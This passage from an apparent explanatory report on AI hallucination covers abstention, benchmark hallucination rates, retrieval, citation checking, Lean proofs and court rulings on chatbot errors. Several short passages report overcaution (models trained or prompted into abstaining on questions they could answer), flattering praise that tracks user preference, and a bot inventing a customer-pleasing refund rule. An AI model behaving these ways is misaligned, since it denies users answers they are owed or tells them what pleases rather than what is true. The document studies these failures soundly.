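These models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, although a model that followed the rule would have abstained more. The extra line had a far larger effect than the threshold, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75.

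Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question when the required confidence is 50% should also decline it when the required confidence is 90%. Without the extra line, the models' choices didn't fit any fixed level of confidence on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case.

The models might have failed only because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model an answer it had given earlier and stated the probability that the answer was correct. If that probability is 0.8, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models were also influenced by their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate how they use the threshold. Still,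 the result suggests that better confidence estimates alone wouldn't make models follow the threshold.

These were small models, and the four large ones in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold. A larger model in Moon's study, with 32 billion weights, also scored better at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the twelve small models did. But larger models don't always follow the threshold. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although its instructions required only 10% confidence to answer.

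*I-CALM* by Zong and colleagues (2026), another study Moon discusses, found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. In principle both should matter, because each raises the confidence a model needs before answering. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward but respond little to the reward's size. In the same study, an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know" caused Llama-3-8B to answer very few questions.

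A developer can have other software apply the rule instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon asked each model for the probability that its answer was true, then adjusted those probabilities using questions with known answers. The software showed an answer only if its adjusted probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it showed answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the prompt that included the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right.

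This advantage depended on making the adjustment with suitable questions. When Moon made the adjustment with one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the software did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. A company using this method would need labelled examples similar to its users' questions.

### Training a model to abstain

Final training can also score abstaining above a wrong answer. For instance, a developer might give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. TruthRL, a training method published in 2025, uses a three-way reward of this kind.

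Such a reward can make a model decline too much. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the training questions correctly but can't tell which ones. If it answers everything, it earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per question, so training will push it to abstain on everything, including the questions it would have gotten right. Once it always abstains, it never produces a right answer that training could reward. Moon cites research by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce a model that always abstains.

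Moon also trained OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that the training hadn't included. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

Neither version stayed cautious when the prompt's wording changed. At a threshold of 0.75, the first version answered about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%, and the second version also went back to answering 93%. The model had learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt, so an evaluation that used only that form would have missed the problem. By contrast, the same training improved a second model's score (Qwen2.5-7B) at the 0.75 threshold,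 which was not used in training.

Training separate models for separate penalties may work better. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model responded only weakly to penalties stated in its prompt, while models each trained for one penalty did well when penalties were high. This approach might suit a legal research tool, where an invented case is always harmful. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, which has to answer both pub quiz questions and questions about medicine doses.

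A hallucination rate doesn't show whether a model declines to answer too often. A program that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, and it outscored four leading models at a penalty of 3. A test therefore needs to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that a developer can't rank first with a model that refuses to answer.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

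The most detailed recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes it as testing both factual recall and abstention when a model lacks the knowledge. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) said the major tests perpetuate hallucination by not penalising wrong answers. It made an exception for work such as programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

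The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. It isn't the share of the model's answers that are false, because the denominator leaves out every question the model got right.

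OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had a reported accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. For every 1,000 questions, it got about 570 right. The hallucination rate covers only the other 430, of which about 370 were wrong answers and 60 were abstentions or partly right answers. Someone who read 86% as a share of all questions would think GPT-5.5 had made more than twice as many errors as it did.

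For newer models, the missing counts can be calculated from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 in early November 2026, so it answered 22% of all questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply an accuracy of about 58.5%.

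| Model | Right, per 1,000 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version of the test) | 570 | 370 | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 | 11% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October. It removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, and most models score lower on the new version.

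Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also made almost five times as many errors. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 680 points to Carbon's 585. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 540 to 460, and with a penalty of 3, it leads by 450 to 20. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.54, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

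OpenAI's newest models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its rate applies to a fairly small group of questions. If a model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a 59% rate would mean 177 wrong answers among the other 300.

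Google's rates have changed the most. In late 2025, The Decoder reported rates on the original test of 88% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1, and 64% for Grok 4. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of all at 4%. The change of questions can hardly explain so large a drop. This suggests that a developer can greatly reduce guessing in a large, capable model, although we can't tell from the scores alone how Google did it.

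The rate has a weakness as a target, because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 10 of the questions it had declined. It would then have 690 right answers, 220 wrong ones and 90 others. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, even though it had made no new errors.

This matters because the hallucination rate now counts towards a prominent ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The index therefore gives developers some reason to discourage guessing, unlike most of the tests in the 2025 survey. But with the counts above, learning those 10 answers would lower the model's combined score on the two parts from 8.36 points to 8.35. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this, since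 a new right answer would always raise the score.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Abstention helps when a model lacks an answer, but models also make mistakes on questions they can usually answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on easy tasks. The test, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

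A model has to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions of a task, which is much harder than succeeding once. If it has a 97% chance of getting each task right and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

The five best of 18 models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each solved every group of tasks at least once over repeated attempts. On average, though, they solved only 85.8% of the groups consistently. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best consistency score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. For the weakest of the 18, the share of groups it could solve at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

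These figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that people would find surprising and kept a starting task only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these tasks than with text.

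An error penalty would do little to reduce such mistakes unless the model could detect when it was making one. The consistency check from the SimpleQA experiment might catch some of them, because a second attempt would often give a different answer. But the user would then get "I don't know" in reply to a question about coffee mugs that the model could answer.

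## Grounding and checking: reliability from outside the model

An assistant that abstains avoids making a false statement, but the person who asked for Mia Holdner's birthday still doesn't have it. If fitting text can't determine which date is right, the obvious remedy is to have the model propose an answer and check it against something outside the model. The protein designers did this when they tested a network's inventions in the laboratory. An assistant's answer might be checked against a document, by another model, by running code or with a proof checker, and these checks differ greatly in how much they can establish.

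### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval is the usual way to ground an answer, which means tying it to a source that can be checked. It typically works like this:

1. Software cuts a collection of documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest embeddings.
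3. The software adds those passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

An assistant with web search may leave the first two steps to a search engine. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each length in the bottom line is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, so the first passage goes into the prompt ahead of the second.

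The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, so a passage can score well without containing the right answer. If the collection includes a page about a different Mia Holdner, a swimmer born on June 3, that page may score as high as the right one. The assistant will then copy the date accurately from the page but give the wrong person's birthday.

The model can misread even the right page. If the page gives April 1 as Holdner's birthday and June 3 as the date of a first concert, the model may pick the wrong one. It may also take a date from its weights and cite a real article about Holdner that never mentions a birthday. This error is hard to notice because the link works and the article is about the right person. The source can also be wrong, and if the search finds nothing useful, the model guesses as it would have without the search.

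### Checking the citations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how often cited sources fail to support an assistant's claims. They wanted a harder test because search had made older ones too easy. GPT-5 with web search correctly answers about 95% of the questions in SimpleQA, one of those older tests, and around 3% of the questions may be faulty.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the assistant answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

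Outside programming, the software checks each claim separately. A language model extracts the claims and their citations, and a planner searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds per claim. The software opens web pages and PDFs in full and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A judging model then decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper stresses that its answers should not change over time.

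The table shows results for two models with and without web search. The first three percentage columns are shares of the claims checked. The programming column is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or similar error.

| Model | Web search | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
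| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Opus 4.5 with programming. Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of any setup tested, about 30%, though that average mixes percentages of claims with percentages of answers.

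The rates without search are high partly because the test requires detailed citations from memory, and half of its research questions come from papers that have been cited only 5 to 30 times. It also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. These rates don't apply to ordinary questions. Both companies have also released several newer models since the test.

Search improved the models' references much more than it improved what the models wrote about them. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedias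 and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between the two models.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model was continuing a text that already contained them. Programming errors, however, became less common over a conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

A smaller experiment suggests that search is most needed for questions about obscure but real items. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, and about ones the researchers had invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. An obscure real item may leave just enough trace in the training text to encourage a guess.

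### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first to test retrieval on a large scale, since courts have sanctioned some of them for filing invented cases. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford released *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. In *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, a Chinese-language commentary, 張 (2026) puts the error rate of legal AI tools at 17% to 34% even at their best.

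Law is difficult for retrieval because a source can be real, relevant and accurately summarised but no longer valid. If a tool retrieves a case that a later court overruled, an answer based on it will be wrong even though the citation passes every check against the document. One set of questions in the Stanford test covered changes in the law.

HalluHard reused four types of question from the Stanford study, including that one, and added 50 questions modelled on California bar exams. The best result with search was the 33.0% for Opus 4.5. HalluHard tested general assistants rather than legal products and counted claims rather than answers, so the two sets of results don't show that nothing has improved since 2024. If each answer makes five claims, and each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, about 41% of answers will contain at least one false claim.

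### Invented references

Invented references were once among the most common hallucinations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, puts the rate of invented citations for the best current models at or near zero.

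Stanford researchers Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and estimated how much of it remained at the end. They called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. An effect that started at 55% could therefore count as expired at 11%, so the label alone doesn't mean that a problem has disappeared.

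| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing references, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinating on niche subjects, inventing software packages |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models favouring their own output when they act as judges |

The other two effects that grew were praise that follows the user's preference and a tendency to choose some "random" numbers more often than others. None of the three is a hallucination, but the first two matter to anyone who uses a model to check another model's work.

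Even so, invented references have spread through the scientific literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025. A separate audit in *The Lancet*, limited to biomedical papers, found 4,046 invented references out of 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Fortune (2026) reports that Topaz, the Columbia researcher who led that audit, began it after an AI tool added a made-up source to Topaz's own work.

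The audits are consistent with the newer test, because papers published in 2025 relied on older models and the audits count only the invented references that authors and editors missed. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references. Looking up a title takes seconds, so these errors got through mostly because nobody checked. Checking whether a real paper supports a particular sentence takes much longer, and in HalluHard, citing a real paper that didn't support the sentence was more common than inventing one.

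### A second model as judge

A second model can do the slow work of checking claims. To test their judge model, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students assess more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took around ten hours. The model agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions.

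Opening the full source made the judge somewhat more accurate. SAFE, an older method that uses only search-engine snippets, agreed with the students on 81.8% of decisions about content. The difference is only about seven claims, all about research, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Disagreement on 12% of decisions is also large compared with a hallucination rate of 30%, although mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The judging model came from OpenAI, but a model from Anthropic had the best average, so the judge doesn't seem to have favoured its own maker in any obvious way.

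A model that checks answers without documents is much less reliable. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, a model whose training data omits Holdner's birthday does no better than a coin toss, on average, at judging whether a given date is right. A second model trained on the same text has the same gap. It might still detect a contradiction or a faulty sum, because those errors are visible in the answer itself.

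*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, tested models that judged references from memory. The first group of models wrongly flagged far more real papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023. They also caught more invented references among the recent entries, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had later training data, did no worse on the recent papers. A later training cut-off only postpones the problem, whereas a checker that looks up titles in a current database avoids most of it.

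### Running the code

Running a program can expose invented features, such as the made-up FastJSON library, because the program stops with an error when it reaches them. But a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but it fails for 2100, which is divisible by 4 and won't be a leap year. If the same model also writes the tests, it may overlook the same case there.

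Running code can also be dangerous. If a model invents the name of a software package, trying to install it normally fails. But if somebody has published a package under that name, the installation succeeds and the computer runs that person's code. Developers therefore run untested code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to other systems.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, in which people or models write proofs for a computer to check. The following proof in Lean shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

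```
theorem even_sum (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if m is twice some whole number a and n is twice some whole number b, then m + n is twice some whole number c. The symbol ∃ means "there is". The next two lines take a and b from the assumptions, and the last line gives a + b as the value of c. The command "omega" then builds a detailed argument that m + n equals 2(a + b).

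Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If the last line proposed a − b instead, the proof would need 2a + 2b to equal 2(a − b), which is false unless b is zero, so Lean would reject it. The kernel checks the result whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and even if "omega" has a bug. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

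Most published mathematics doesn't come in this form. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. A mathematician has to follow the arguments in the other roughly 400 line by line. A wrong sign is easy to miss in prose, but Lean won't accept a complete proof if the wrong sign makes a step invalid.

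Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, and a computer checked it in November. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Claude's tendency to produce plausible text doesn't count against the proof, because the checks didn't depend on plausibility.

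People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who forgot this convention could prove a statement that looks like a familiar fact but means something else. A statement can also rest on impossible assumptions. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about a whole number assumed to be both even and odd, because no such number exists.

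To trust the result on the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the 17 million lines. The statement is short: apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

### What each check can guarantee

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | Where it applies |
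|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with citations | The answer points to a source that a reader can compare with it | Searching, longer prompts and keeping documents current | Facts that somebody has written down |
| Second model as judge | The judge found no error, and people have to measure how often it is wrong | Extra model runs and searches for each claim | Almost any text |
| Running code | The program gave the expected results for the inputs tried | Writing good tests and running the code safely | Programs and calculations |
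| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Writing out every step in a formal language | Mathematics and exactly defined properties of software |

The stronger guarantees cover fewer questions. No proof can derive Holdner's birthday from the axioms of mathematics. A programmer could add "Holdner was born on June 3" to Lean as an axiom, and Lean would then accept everything that follows from it, but the date would still be wrong. A birth register can settle the question, provided the assistant finds the right entry and copies it correctly.

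An assistant can combine several checks in one answer. If a user asks how many days old Holdner is, it can retrieve the date of birth and run a short program to count the days. The program removes the risk of an arithmetic mistake, but the answer is still only as reliable as the retrieved date.

### Whether checking only moves the problem

An outside checker can remove most of a model's errors even if it is sometimes wrong itself. Suppose 30 of an assistant's 100 claims are false, and the checker catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It lets through 3 false claims and 63 true ones, so the false share falls from 30% to about 4.5%, but the user never sees the other 7 true claims.

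That calculation assumes the checker doesn't share the assistant's mistakes. Suppose half of the false claims are myths the checker also accepts. All 15 of those get through, along with 1 or 2 of the others, so about 21% of the accepted claims are false. The objection is therefore strongest against a second model that learned from similar text and has no documents to consult. Asking the same model again has the same weakness, since it can repeat a myth every time.

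The objection is weaker when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Lean relies on the same difference. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking a step requires only fixed rules. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and separate checkers can test the same proof.

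Checking a fact about the world requires evidence that the model lacked. Clerks recorded each date in the register of births from someone who knew it, whereas the assistant's guess of June 3 had no such connection to Holdner. The user therefore has better reason to believe an answer from the register, even though the register may contain mistakes.

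## Defect: what "working as designed" means for engineers and for liability

Some false answers will get past every check, and then someone has to decide what to repair and who should pay. Saying the model worked as designed doesn't settle either question, because the design itself may be defective.

Engineers judge a product against its specification, a statement of what it must do. A bug is a departure from the specification. The specification itself is wrong if a product can meet it and still fail the people it is for. A known limit is a shortcoming nobody can currently remove, so the product has to work despite it. For example, steel expands in hot weather, so engineers leave gaps in bridges.

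### A bot that invents a refund rule

Suppose a shoe shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its customer-service bot tells a customer that the limit is 60 days. The bot is a language model with software that finds the shop's return policy and adds it to the prompt. The 60-day limit is a hallucination whatever caused it, but the right fix depends on the cause.

The engineer may find in the logs that the policy never reached the prompt because somebody had renamed the file. If the specification required every refund answer to be based on that policy, this is a bug, and retraining the model would waste time. The engineer instead corrects the file name, makes the bot decline refund questions when the policy is missing, and adds a test for this failure.

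Suppose the policy did reach the prompt, but the specification required only friendly answers that customers rate highly. A generous refund rule does well by that measure, just as a false "yes" did in the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues studied. The engineer won't find a broken part, so the team has to add a requirement that refund answers match the policy, then use it to choose between versions of the bot.

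That requirement can be hard to write. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2026 keynote that software engineering has a complicated relationship with "correctness". According to yuxili's *Does correctness still matter?*, one of her points was that much tacit knowledge is not in a form models can learn from. The shop's staff may all know that the manager accepts late returns from regular customers, although nobody has written it down.

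Finally, suppose the specification includes the requirement and the policy is in the prompt, but the bot still gets the rule wrong in 1 of every 500 answers. If no available model or training method brings this to zero, the team faces a known limit. It can have ordinary software insert the shop's own wording instead or, if that isn't practical, add a check. With 20,000 refund questions a month, the bot would get the rule wrong about 40 times. A check that caught 90% of those errors would leave 4, which the shop could probably afford to honour.

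A team that knows a chatbot can produce false statements and still lets it answer alone, with no check and no way to put things right, has written a bad specification. The fault is in the design, as it would be if an engineer left out the gaps a bridge needs for its steel to expand.

### Manufacturing defects and design defects

Product liability law makes a similar distinction. In the United States, it is mostly state law, and many courts draw on a summary that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under its rules, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective. Courts in some states, including California,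 also consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

If a ladder's rung snaps because of a bad weld, the injured person can use the maker's drawings to show what the rung should have been like. But if every ladder of that model tips over because its base is too narrow, the complaint is about the design itself. "It worked as designed" is therefore a defence against a claim of a manufacturing defect, but not against a claim of a design defect.

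For a language model, a damaged copy of the weights on one server would be something like a manufacturing defect, while a tendency to guess, shared by every copy, would be part of the design. Someone harmed by a guess could call the consistency check from the SimpleQA experiment a reasonable alternative design, since it removed many wrong answers. The developer could reply that the check also reduced accuracy somewhat and needed at least twice as much computing.

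American courts may not reach that question, because it isn't clear that a chatbot's words are a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

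The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

The revised directive, which doesn't use the American categories, treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. A maker therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the product matched its design. A maker has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence for some products. The defence would be hard to use for hallucination, which developers have documented for years.

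The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is more like that column or a faulty program.

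Neither system of product liability would normally help the shoe shop's customer, who has lost only money. The best-known rulings on false answers from chatbots and AI search have come from other areas of law.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had given a customer a false rule about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and was refused.

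The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there.

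Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

People often cite the case as an example of hallucination, but Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal didn't need to know, because the airline's duty was to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, whatever produced them.

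### The radio host and the sceptical journalist

In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group, and Walters sued for defamation. His suit appears to have been the first such case over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

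OpenAI had tried a version of the design argument, suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs can never really count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge's narrower reasons concerned what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed, as the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings about it. The lawsuit was also more recent than the information ChatGPT had, and Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

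Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would hallucinate. The judge answered that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it had taken. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and had not challenged OpenAI's expert evidence about its efforts to reduce hallucination. On this reasoning, releasing a product with a known limit is not negligent in itself, and a claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable steps to deal with that limit.

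Walters had also admitted that he suffered no actual damages, so his case was weak. Goldman thinks it offers only limited lessons. If general warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, hardly anyone could win one against a chatbot's maker. Goldman also worries about judging OpenAI by its industry's standards, since a company of its size largely sets them.

### The publisher and the search engine

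In May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) had to decide who was responsible for an overview that Google's AI had written above its search results. In January, someone had searched for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies, though the publisher said it had no connection to them. None of the cited sources made that link, and the first didn't mention the publisher.

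Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should be liable only for obvious violations that somebody had reported. German courts give ordinary search engines this protection, because the operator can't check every page it lists and people couldn't use the internet without such a service. The Munich court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had organised the material in its own way and added claims that the sources didn't contain. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The company could also have compared the overview with its source pages, but didn't, even after the publisher complained.

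The court also rejected the argument that users could check the overview by following its links. A statement that makes sense by itself is still harmful even if further research would disprove it, and German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines. The overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

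The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was interim, and Google said it would appeal, according to the magazine Security Management. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that this judgment and another German decision on AI answers take different approaches. Under both, however, a provider is in principle liable for an AI output that counts as its own statement.

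The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they seem. Walters sought money for a statement that one reader had seen and disbelieved, and American law required proof of fault for that claim. The German publisher wanted Google to stop showing a statement to the public, which a German court can order without finding anyone at fault. The Georgia judge considered a reader who had seen repeated warnings, while the Munich judges considered ordinary users of a feature that displayed none. Neither ruling depended on whether the model had malfunctioned.

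### Invented citations in court

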